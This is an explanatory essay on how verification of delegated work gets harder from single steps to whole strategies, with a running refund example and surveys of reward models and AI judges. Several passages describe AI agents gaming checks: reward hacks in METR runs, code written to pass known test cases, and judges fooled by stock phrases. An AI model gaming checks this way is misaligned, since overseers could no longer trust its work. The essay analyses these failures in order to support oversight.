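# How Verification Difficulty Changes from Single Steps to Whole Strategies

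## What are the levels of a task, and what does it mean to verify work?

Delegation means that one party, which economists call the principal, hands work to another, called the agent. The agent is increasingly software. An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that uses tools such as a code editor or a database over many steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, stresses that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. The agent may also have its own aims or withhold information that the principal would want.

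The principal eventually has to decide whether to accept what the agent has done. That may mean judging a single action, a finished piece of work, a large undertaking or the plan behind it. How hard it is to decide well depends a good deal on which of these the principal is judging.

### Four levels of one job

Suppose an online furniture company delegates refunds to a contractor or an AI agent. The contractor or agent runs a database command that sends £80 back to the customer who placed order 4471. That command is a **step**, which means a single action or line of reasoning. Other examples are an edit to a line of code and an inference such as "this customer paid twice, so one payment should go back".

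Typing commands by hand is impractical with thousands of customers, so the company asks for a refund button on its support staff's screen. The button is a **feature**, a bounded piece of finished work with its own purpose. Software developers often submit a feature as a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before merging it into the rest of the code.

The button is part of a new payments system, which also has to charge cards, catch fraud, keep accounts and match the bank's records every night. That system is a **project**, meaning many features that must work together to reach a stated goal. The company decided to build payments in-house and stop paying an outside provider. It could have spent the same year of engineering time on faster delivery, or not taken on a project at all. **Strategy** is choosing which goals and projects to pursue, and why.

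### Size and abstraction

These levels mix two scales, size and abstraction. Size is the amount of work involved. Abstraction is the distance from concrete action, and a rough measure of it is how many times one has to ask "what is that for?" before reaching the matter in dispute. The two usually increase together, but one can increase without the other.

Short work can be harder to verify than long work. A two-page memo that recommends building payments in-house takes ten minutes to read, but the board may still be arguing about it a year later. A code change that replaces one date format with another across 40,000 lines is easier to verify, because the new format on each line is either right or wrong. The same edit can also be easy to verify as code and hard to verify as a business decision. Shortening the refund window from 30 days to 14 is a step if judged by size, since it changes only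 two characters, and a reviewer can check the code at a glance. But whether the company should make the change depends on its customers, its competitors and consumer law, which the reviewer can't see in the edit.

In 1986 the engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed an "abstraction hierarchy" for designing the control-room screens from which people supervise complex machinery. It described a plant on the same two scales, through part-whole relations (a pump is part of a cooling system) and means-end relations (the pump is there to carry heat away). The refund button is likewise part of the payments system, which is a means to cheaper payments. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain*, a journal article that works through examples from power stations, argues that Rasmussen's scheme has methodological and conceptual problems. If levels are hard to define in a power station,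 they will be no easier to define in an online shop, so the borders between feature, project and strategy are best treated as rough.

AI researchers have a well-developed measure of task size alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and used the human time as the length of each task. The shortest tasks are single steps that take one to thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The easiest meaningful steps of a real software project, such as configuring a common open-source package, take about ten minutes. The shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take around an hour. Eight-hour tasks are valuable pieces of software work, such as getting a tool for testing trading rules to run about thirty times faster.

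This range includes steps, features and small projects. Even the longest tasks are not strategies, because someone had already chosen the goal and a program could score the result. The largest tasks are thousands of times the size of the smallest but hardly more abstract.

The size of a task is not just the total hours of work in it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the evaluation organisation keeps its measurements, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The distinction matters just as much for checking. Ten clerks can divide a thousand separate refunds between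 them, but ten reviewers who each read a tenth of the payments system may all approve their share and miss a fault in how the parts work together.

### What it means to verify

**Verification** is judging whether delegated work is good enough to accept, by any means, such as a proof, a test, a second opinion or a look at the bank balance. Software engineers often use the word more narrowly, for checking that a product meets its **specification**, the statement of what the work is supposed to achieve. They use **validation** for asking whether the specification describes what anyone wants. Under the broad definition, validation is part of verification, because work that meets a mistaken specification is not good enough to accept.

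Suppose the specification for the refund button lets support staff refund any order less than 30 days old, in full, once, to the card that paid. A tester tries it on fifty orders, and it works every time. Then a customer who paid half the price with a gift card asks for a refund. The button sends the full price to the customer's bank card, as specified, so the customer gets cash for the gift card. Further testing against the same specification would never have caught this problem, because finding it required asking what the company wanted refunds to do.

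A reviewer can usually validate a specification or goal against the level above it. The button's specification can be validated against the goal of the payments system, and that goal against the strategy. The strategy has nothing written above it, only the wishes and judgement of the people who own the company. Validation therefore probably takes up more of the work of verification at each higher level, and checking against a specification takes up less.

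The other distinction is between a **process check**, which assesses how the agent did the work, and an **outcome check**, which assesses the result regardless of how the agent reached it. Both are possible at every level, though they become very different activities.

| Level | Refund example | Specification | Process check | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | The command for order 4471 | Return £80 to the card that paid, once | Read the command before it runs | Look up the payment afterwards |
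| Feature | The refund button | Staff can refund any order under 30 days old | Read the code change | Press the button on test orders |
| Project | The payments system | Handle all charges and refunds, and match the bank's records nightly | Review the design and the history of changes | Run it beside the old provider for a month and compare the totals |
| Strategy | Building payments in-house | Make payments cheaper over five years without losing sales | Examine the forecasts and the rejected alternatives | Compare costs and sales with the forecasts, years later |

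Each kind of check misses things that the other can catch. An agent that knows the fifty test orders could write code that gives the right answer for those fifty and no others. The code would pass the outcome check, but anyone who read it would see the trick. Conversely, a careful engineer can follow every rule of good practice and still produce a button that charges the customer a second time.

METR uses both outcome checks and process checks. A program scores each run of an AI agent, which is an outcome check. METR then uses language models, keyword searches and people to search the runs for "reward hacks", cases where the agent earned the score without doing the task. Several human reviewers go over the suspicious runs before the results count. This is a lot of process checking for tasks that METR designed to be easy to score. The scores also cover only part of what a principal would care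 about. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when judges assess the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

### Three quantities inside "difficulty"

People who call one kind of work harder to verify than another may be referring to any of three quantities: the chance *e* of misjudging one item, the cost *c* of judging it, and the number *n* of items. Tomašev and colleagues usefully list verifiability as a trait of tasks separate from complexity, duration and subjectivity. But they define it as the relative difficulty *and* cost of validating an outcome, which combines *e* and *c*. Their examples are mathematical proofs, where both are low, and open-ended research, where both are high. Between these extremes, one is often high while the other is low. A blood test can be expensive and nearly certain, while a hunch about a job candidate is free and often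 wrong.

The total effort of checking everything is *n* × *c*, and the expected number of misjudged items is *n* × *e*. Suppose the refund agent issues 2,000 commands a day, and a reviewer takes 15 seconds to judge each one and gets 99.5% right. Each command is very easy to judge, but reviewing them all takes 8 hours and 20 minutes a day and leaves about ten misjudged. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without any is (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.995²⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 23,000.

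Now suppose the strategy memo takes three days to assess, and assessors get such memos wrong 40% of the time. That error rate is eighty times the rate for a command. But the company faces only one such memo every few years, so it can spare the three days. Which level is harder to verify therefore depends on whether difficulty is measured per item or in total. The memo is harder per item, but the commands, though easy to check one at a time, are unmanageable in total.

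The arithmetic is simpler than real life, partly because errors are seldom independent. If the agent has confused pounds with euros, it will repeat the mistake in every foreign order, and a reviewer who samples twenty of those orders will find it, so the effective *n* is much smaller. Sampling is unlikely to catch a single unusual command that empties an account. The three quantities also affect one another. A reviewer who spends five seconds per command instead of fifteen will presumably miss more, and attention fades over a long run of routine approvals, which is known as approval fatigue.

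The harm that a mistake would do affects how much checking is worthwhile, but it is separate from how difficult the checking is. Tomašev and colleagues rightly give criticality and reversibility their own entries. The company can usually recover a mistaken £80 refund but may never recover a deleted table of payments, even though the command that deletes the table is no harder to read.

### Why the question has become pressing

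AI agents have pushed up *n*. The standard measure of how much work they can do unaided is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

*t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half.

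The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

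The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal proportional increases in human time also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If task length is an uneven guide to how hard a task is to do, there is little reason to trust it as a guide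 to how hard the result is to check.

A horizon also doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A principal who receives a finished two-hour job cannot tell from its length which group it belongs to. Success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

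Companies already give AI agents work of this size. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its researchers often run several agent sessions at once.

Suppose the furniture company tells an agent to "build the refund button and move the old refunds across", and the agent takes 600 actions to do it. At half a minute each, reading them all takes five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so reading the actions could easily take longer than the agent took to perform them. With four agents, the reading fills half a work week. In practice, the principal will skip most of the steps and judge something larger, hoping that checking finished work is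 easier than doing it, though researchers dispute this.

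## Is checking work easier than doing it at every level?

The belief that checking work is easier than doing it has a credible origin in computer science. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the usual example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, nobody has a practical way to recover the primes. But anyone can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them.

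Complexity theorists put problems like this in a class called NP. Roughly, a problem is in NP if a correct solution is quick to check, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that are also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI for work that has no automatic score, attributes the difference to search. Anyone who can check solutions can also find them by proposing candidates and testing each one, but there may be far too many to try. A checker receives a single candidate, so it doesn't need to search. Similarly, an engineer may try five designs for the refund button, while the reviewer reads only the one that worked.

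### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), objects to using NP as evidence that checking is generally easier than solving. NP contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the theory shows that checking is easier only among problems chosen for being easy to check. It doesn't show whether a payments system or a business plan resembles those problems.

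Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. *The Halting Problem*, an explainer from the University of Waterloo, points out that running the program and waiting doesn't settle it. A program that is still running after a week might stop the next day or never.

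No cleverer test can work for every program either. Suppose a tester always gave the right answer. Someone could write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the tester predicts a halt and halting if it predicts a loop. The tester would be wrong about that program, so no such tester can exist. Even very short programs can be hard to judge. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, with *n* greater than 2, and stop if they find any. Deciding whether that program halts means settling Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

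The comparison is a little unfair to the checker, because the producer can choose one easy program while the checker has to handle any program. Anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will finish, without needing a universal tester. The newsletter Computer Things makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem rules out a perfect bug finder for all programs, but a good one for a particular kind of program may still be possible with a lot of work.

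How hard work is to check also depends heavily on the evidence the producer supplies with it. For example, it is easy to make a number that is the product of exactly two primes. A checker who receives only the number has to factor it, which is infeasible if the primes are large enough, but one who also receives the primes can finish in moments.

### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that whoever assigns the work can refuse results that are hard to judge. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that might be 6.0000001 inches. They don't need a precision instrument, because they can ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one they can't understand can also send it back. The furniture company could likewise reject any refund button whose code its reviewer can't follow. Some of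 the rejected code would be correct, but that waste matters less when an AI agent can redo the work in minutes.

Christiano also argued that the principal doesn't have to find the flaws alone. Finding out whether a large program has a security hole may be extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of one is much easier, because the reporter can point to the faulty line or carry out the attack. A second AI system could search for flaws, so that people only have to confirm them. This idea is behind debate and other methods that use AI critics. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking C programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

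Wentworth replied that adversarial pressure changes the problem. Sending back doubtful work doesn't protect against bad work that looks fine, and a producer who gains by passing the check will tend to supply such work. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

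Experiments with AI judges suggest that the pressure is real. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automated checkers, reports that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average rate at which Meta's Llama-3-70B accepted wrong answers to 80.6%. The figure for OpenAI's o1 was only 6.0%, so some judges resist much better than others. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a good checker must be accurate, take few resources to run, and remain robust when someone trains the producer against it. It finds such checkers only in formal domains such as proofs, games and program execution. That standard is probably too strict for a contractor who submits one refund button, but it is reasonable for an AI system that has tried millions of times to pass a checker during training.

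The two also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Christiano asked for examples of software holes that are hard to confirm even after someone points them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so a lack of examples shows little. Christiano suggested looking at intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten, or a hundred hours to notice, in fields where the truth eventually comes out. This is a good test for software, because a working attack proves that the flaw exists, but it is much less useful for strategy, where no proof is as conclusive.

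### Faults the buyer doesn't know to look for

Some faults go unnoticed even when nobody is trying to hide them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post from June 2024, Wentworth predicts that serious research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard, water bottle or fridge, would reveal flaws that the buyer would happily have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so makers have little reason to improve these products. For example, a desk and screen can hold the neck at a bad angle, but the ache starts hours later with no obvious cause.

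A critic could help with the desk, because someone who hears about the neck angle can try a different one. But Wentworth doubts that a critic could settle which fridge best fits a buyer's long-term values. Even a mathematical proof would rest on assumptions about those values, and buyers may not understand themselves well enough to check them.

One answer is that checking should be compared with doing the work oneself. A buyer who overlooks several faults in a fridge would still build a far worse one. This supports the claim that checking is easier than doing, but leaves open whether checking is good enough to rely on. For example, the refund button's tester would have recognised the gift-card fault at once, but had no reason to look for it.

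### "There is a fault here" and "there is no fault anywhere"

Part of the disagreement comes from failing to separate showing that a piece of work has a fault from showing that it has none. One example is enough to prove a fault. If the refund button sends gift-card money to a customer's bank card once, the button is faulty. Showing that the button has no fault means ruling out every way it could go wrong. Christiano's point about confirming flaws concerns the first claim, but a principal who is about to accept the work often wants the second. Even after every flaw a critic reports has been fixed, another search might find more.

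The second claim gets harder to check as the work grows, sometimes very quickly. Suppose ten yes-or-no circumstances affect a refund, such as whether the customer used a gift card or paid in euros. They combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which a computer testing a thousand per second could check in about a second. If thirty circumstances affect the whole payments system, there are over a billion combinations, and the same computer would need about twelve days. With forty, it would need about 35 years. Someone can hide a fault in just one of those combinations, so a checker may have to test them all to find it. A machine-checked proof can sometimes cover every case without running each one.

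The work of checking does not grow this way if the claim is only that faults are *rare*. If 300 randomly chosen refunds all go through correctly, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of refunds fail, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A sample of 300 is enough whether the system handles ten thousand refunds or ten million. This level of confidence is often good enough for £80 refunds, but not for rare commands that could cause ruinous damage.

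Recent work in software security has tested Christiano's claim about stated flaws in practice. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, people had carefully assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. So people can confirm large numbers of flaws that an AI system found first. But the AI made flaws so easy to find that human capacity to check, report and fix them became the bottleneck. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports.

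False reports also take time to check. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* and earlier posts that fewer than one in twenty of the security reports sent to curl in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and that some of the others took a long time to debunk. In 2026 the reports became much better and more frequent, arriving more than once a day. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each one takes hours to days of work, and that the better reports take longer.

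Much of that time goes on deciding what a flaw means. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted 45 findings from an AI scanner. Five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 were real faults in the code. Three weren't bugs at all, and the remaining one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Even confirming a stated flaw gets harder when the claim is about purposes and consequences, because judging whether a bug is dangerous requires knowing how people use the tool as well as what the code does.

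### What makes a task easy to verify

AI researcher Jason Wei offers a more systematic way to compare tasks. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five conditions that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
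5. It is possible to rank solutions by how good they are, beyond marking them right or wrong.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Its conditions are about training, which requires scoring an enormous number of attempts. A principal who judges one payments system doesn't need to check thousands of them at once, but the conditions still help compare the levels of the refund example.

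| Level | Agreed standard? | Takes seconds? | Many at once? | Verdict tracks quality? | Can be ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: refund order 4471 | Yes: £80, once, to the right card | Yes: one lookup | Yes: a script can match every refund to its order | Closely | Hardly: it is right or wrong |
| Feature: the refund button | Mostly, until a case such as the gift card comes up | Yes, once someone has written tests | Yes, with the same tests | Fairly well, for the cases tested | Partly: by share of tests passed |
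| Project: the payments system | Partly: records must match, but managers may differ on how strict fraud checks should be | No: a month beside the old provider | Hardly: each version needs its own trial | Loosely: a quiet month says little about the Christmas rush | Partly: by cost and error rate |
| Strategy: building in-house | No: owners weigh cost, risk and control differently | No: years | No: the company lives through only one choice | Weakly: a recession can sink a good plan | Only by forecasts |

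The step meets four of the conditions, and the strategy meets none of them. But a step that is easy to check may be just as easy to do. Reading a refund command takes about as long as typing it, so a principal saves little by checking individual steps instead of doing them. Wei gives a similar example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where the checker has to do the sum again. The saving is probably largest for features, where a good set of tests can check in seconds what took an engineer a week. A strategy such as "Build payments in-house" can take longer to check than to propose. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

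Wei also treats Instagram as easy to verify, because engineers need years to build such a site but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site leaks private messages, because confirming that it doesn't means ruling out a fault anywhere in the site.

Work done in advance, such as Wei's examples of writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make checking easier, but someone has to get the tests right. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked AI agents to write checking programs and found that, in all 36 configurations, the programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Many programs rejected everything. AI judges that read answers tend to make the opposite error. On one set of mathematics problems in *Checking the Checkers*, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right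 ones. A principal who also delegates the tests therefore has to verify the tests as well as the work.

### How missed faults add up

Even an excellent check on each step may leave a long job with faults in it. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, the agent makes a fault in 1% of them, and a check catches 90% of the faults. The agent makes ten faults on average, and one gets through. The chance that any one step contains a surviving fault is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the chance that the whole job is clean is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, for *n* steps, a fault rate *f* and a catch rate *d*,

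P(clean) = (1 − *f*(1 − *d*))ⁿ ≈ exp(−*n* · *f* · (1 − *d*))

With 10,000 steps and the same check, the chance of a result with no faults falls to about 1 in 22,000. For the 1,000-step job to have no faults 99% of the time, the check would have to catch 99.9% of them.

A moderately good check can let an agent complete many more steps without an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, then *H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*). At 99% accuracy per step, *H* is about 69. If a check catches and corrects 90% of the errors, accuracy rises to 99.9% and *H* to about 693.

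These calculations assume that faults are independent, that every step is equally risky and that nobody repairs a fault later. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary pairing words with numbers, named one or more words each turn and asked for a running total. When they planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) warns against too much pessimism, because error rates can fall partway through a text. An agent that runs its own tests can also find and correct an early mistake.

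When faults share a cause, more jobs come out clean, but the average number of surviving faults stays the same. Suppose the ten expected faults come in batches of ten, each from a single misunderstanding like the mix-up of pounds and euros. If the check catches or misses whole batches, one fault still survives per job on average, but about 90% of jobs are now clean and most of the rest contain ten faults. The principal will therefore see a longer run of clean jobs before a failure, and the failure will be much worse.

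Shared blind spots weaken repeated checks in a similar way. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of faults would together catch 99%, and the 1,000-step job would be clean about 90% of the time. If both miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine models from seven families. They judged how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

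*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have coincided on fewer than one. Sentence pairs are often ambiguous, which may make the overlap look worse than it would be for code. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found much the same with a different panel, whose ten judges were worth about 3.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so better judges may not be more independent ones.

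### Stronger agents make less visible mistakes

The catch rate also depends on who did the work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. Each model wrote 64 answers to each problem. The judges assessed up to eight from each set, half right and half wrong where possible. They had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before each verdict.

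The judges rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but did not consistently accept more wrong ones. Case studies suggested that this was because judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own answers were more likely to be wrong on hard problems.

Errors were harder to catch when a stronger model had produced the answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so their wrong answers looked sound. On hard mathematics problems, using better judges raised the average of the rates for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones only to about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Two judges that reasoned at greater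 length also caught fewer errors when the answers came from stronger models.

All these models are now old, and each problem had a single correct answer, so the study is better evidence about steps than about projects. A later test with false citations supports the same conclusion. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GPT-5.1 missed about a third of the false citations it had written itself, while the three models compared caught at least 92% of the false citations that used adversarial tricks. Plausible mistakes may sometimes be harder to spot than attempts to deceive.

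Better agents also make fewer mistakes, which could more than make up for the lower catch rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the two catch rates from the mathematics problems applied to the 1,000-step job. A weaker agent with a 1% fault rate makes ten faults, and 3.2 remain after the check. A stronger agent makes half as many, but 4.15 remain. It would have to make over 60% fewer faults than the weaker agent to have fewer left after the check.

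## How reliably can single steps be judged?

The chance that a long task ends up free of errors depends heavily on the share of errors that a check catches at each step. Researchers have studied this share most closely in mathematical reasoning, where steps are probably easiest to check. A language model writes its solution line by line, each line either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, and mathematicians agree on the rules.

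### Training a model to mark the working

People can't read every line that models write, so researchers train a second model to score what they write. It is called a reward model because its scores can serve as rewards for training other models. It can learn from outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer was right, or from step labels, which people attach to each line.

To collect step labels, researchers ask people to mark each line of a model's solutions as right or wrong. A reward model is then trained to predict the mark for each line from the solution up to the end of that line. After enough examples, it can mark solutions that nobody has read. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the probabilities that its lines are right. A solution with ten lines at 0.98 scores about 0.82. If one line drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.25.

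*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of step labels and final-answer labels. It used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Annotators looked for the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels.

One version of the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. A second learned from only those of its own attempts that reached the right answer. The first got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the second 23.5%, so training on human solutions hardly improved the answers, but it did improve the reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 11.4% of those from the first version contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% from the second. One such solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly found that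 someone uses 12 face masks in two days.

Uesato and colleagues trained reward models on either step labels or outcome labels, then used each to pick the best of 96 solutions from a model trained by imitation. The two kinds of labels performed almost alike. With outcome labels, 14.8% of the chosen answers were wrong, and 4.4% of the correct ones came from solutions with a faulty step. With step labels, the figures were 14.1% and 3.5%. The reward model trained on outcomes had apparently learned to check steps, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time.

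Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that their result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other domains, a bad step can improve the outcome. For example, a refund agent that pesters customers into leaving five-star ratings would get a good outcome label.

The human marks were also less reliable than the percentages suggest, even though the problems were meant for schoolchildren. The 11.4% for the imitator is an average over two raters. It falls to 4.8% if a fault counts only when both raters found one, and rises to 18.0% if one rater is enough. So both raters found a fault in only about a quarter of the solutions that at least one of them marked as faulty.

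*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder set of problems, MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, mostly stopping at the first mistake. For labelling, the researchers mainly chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since each contained a mistake it had failed to detect. In a smaller simulation, this selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones.

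To test the result, the researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had each reward model choose one. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, more often than the model trained on outcome labels or a majority vote. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

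The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled version with smaller models, using the large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. The experiment may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference between the two, since a few step labels give similar results to many outcome labels, and step labels do better when both are plentiful.

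The 78.2% is how often the reward model picked a solution with a correct answer, not how often it marked steps correctly. A reward model can misjudge many steps and still rank a sound solution first. OpenAI also set a modest standard for its human labellers, admitting those who agreed with the researchers' own marks on at least 75% of a set of trial questions.

### What work since 2025 has found

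*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests in which existing reward models trained to judge individual steps usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General-purpose models prompted to criticise each step did better. Models that reason about a step seem to handle unfamiliar mathematics better than models that have learned what good steps look like.

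Human labels may also be less necessary than they seemed in 2023. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that reasons through a solution in writing, then gives a verdict on the whole. Training rewards it only for correct verdicts, but it also gets better at marking individual steps. If one bad step makes a solution wrong, the judge has to find bad steps to predict the outcome. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect by chance.

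A program can also replace the learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attaches a contract to each operation, stating what kind of input and output it must have, and a computer checks every step against its contract. No one has to label anything, and persuasive wording from the producer can't influence a type check. But the check covers only what the contract states. The refund command could satisfy a contract that requires a positive sum in pounds and a valid order number, yet still refund the wrong customer.

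Researchers have also extended step labels beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a model that labels each step of a laboratory protocol, identifies the type of error and evaluates the protocol as a whole. Steps are harder to judge when they are actions with consequences, as they are for AI agents.

### Steps that act on the world

Unlike a mathematician, who can cross out a bad line, an agent can't undo some steps, such as sending an email. An agent's steps are also right or wrong only relative to a goal. The same command to look up order 4471 is correct if the customer asked about that order, pointless if the customer asked about opening hours, and a breach of privacy if the request came from a stranger.

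Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, built a test of how well models judge such steps. They gave 200 tasks to five AI models, which produced 1,000 runs containing 8,509 steps. The tasks included answering questions from several documents, researching on the web, calling software tools and serving customers under company rules. Two people with computer science degrees and experience of language models labelled every step:

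- **+1** if the step was correct and moved the task forward
- **0** if it was reasonable but made little difference, such as following a valid link to a page that turned out to be down
- **−1** if it was wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output or breaking a policy

The label 0 has no real counterpart in a proof. Agents often have to try things to find out how a system works, and it would be unfair to call every fruitless search a mistake. Fan and colleagues also give −1 to every step that depends on an earlier wrong step, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If the refund agent looks up the wrong customer, for example, refunding that customer also gets −1, even if the agent carries out the refund correctly.

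The two labellers, who could see each whole run, agreed on 89.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues report a chance-corrected score of 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. The labellers had official solutions and suggested labels from three AI models to help them. When other people relabelled 100 of the runs without the AI suggestions, they matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

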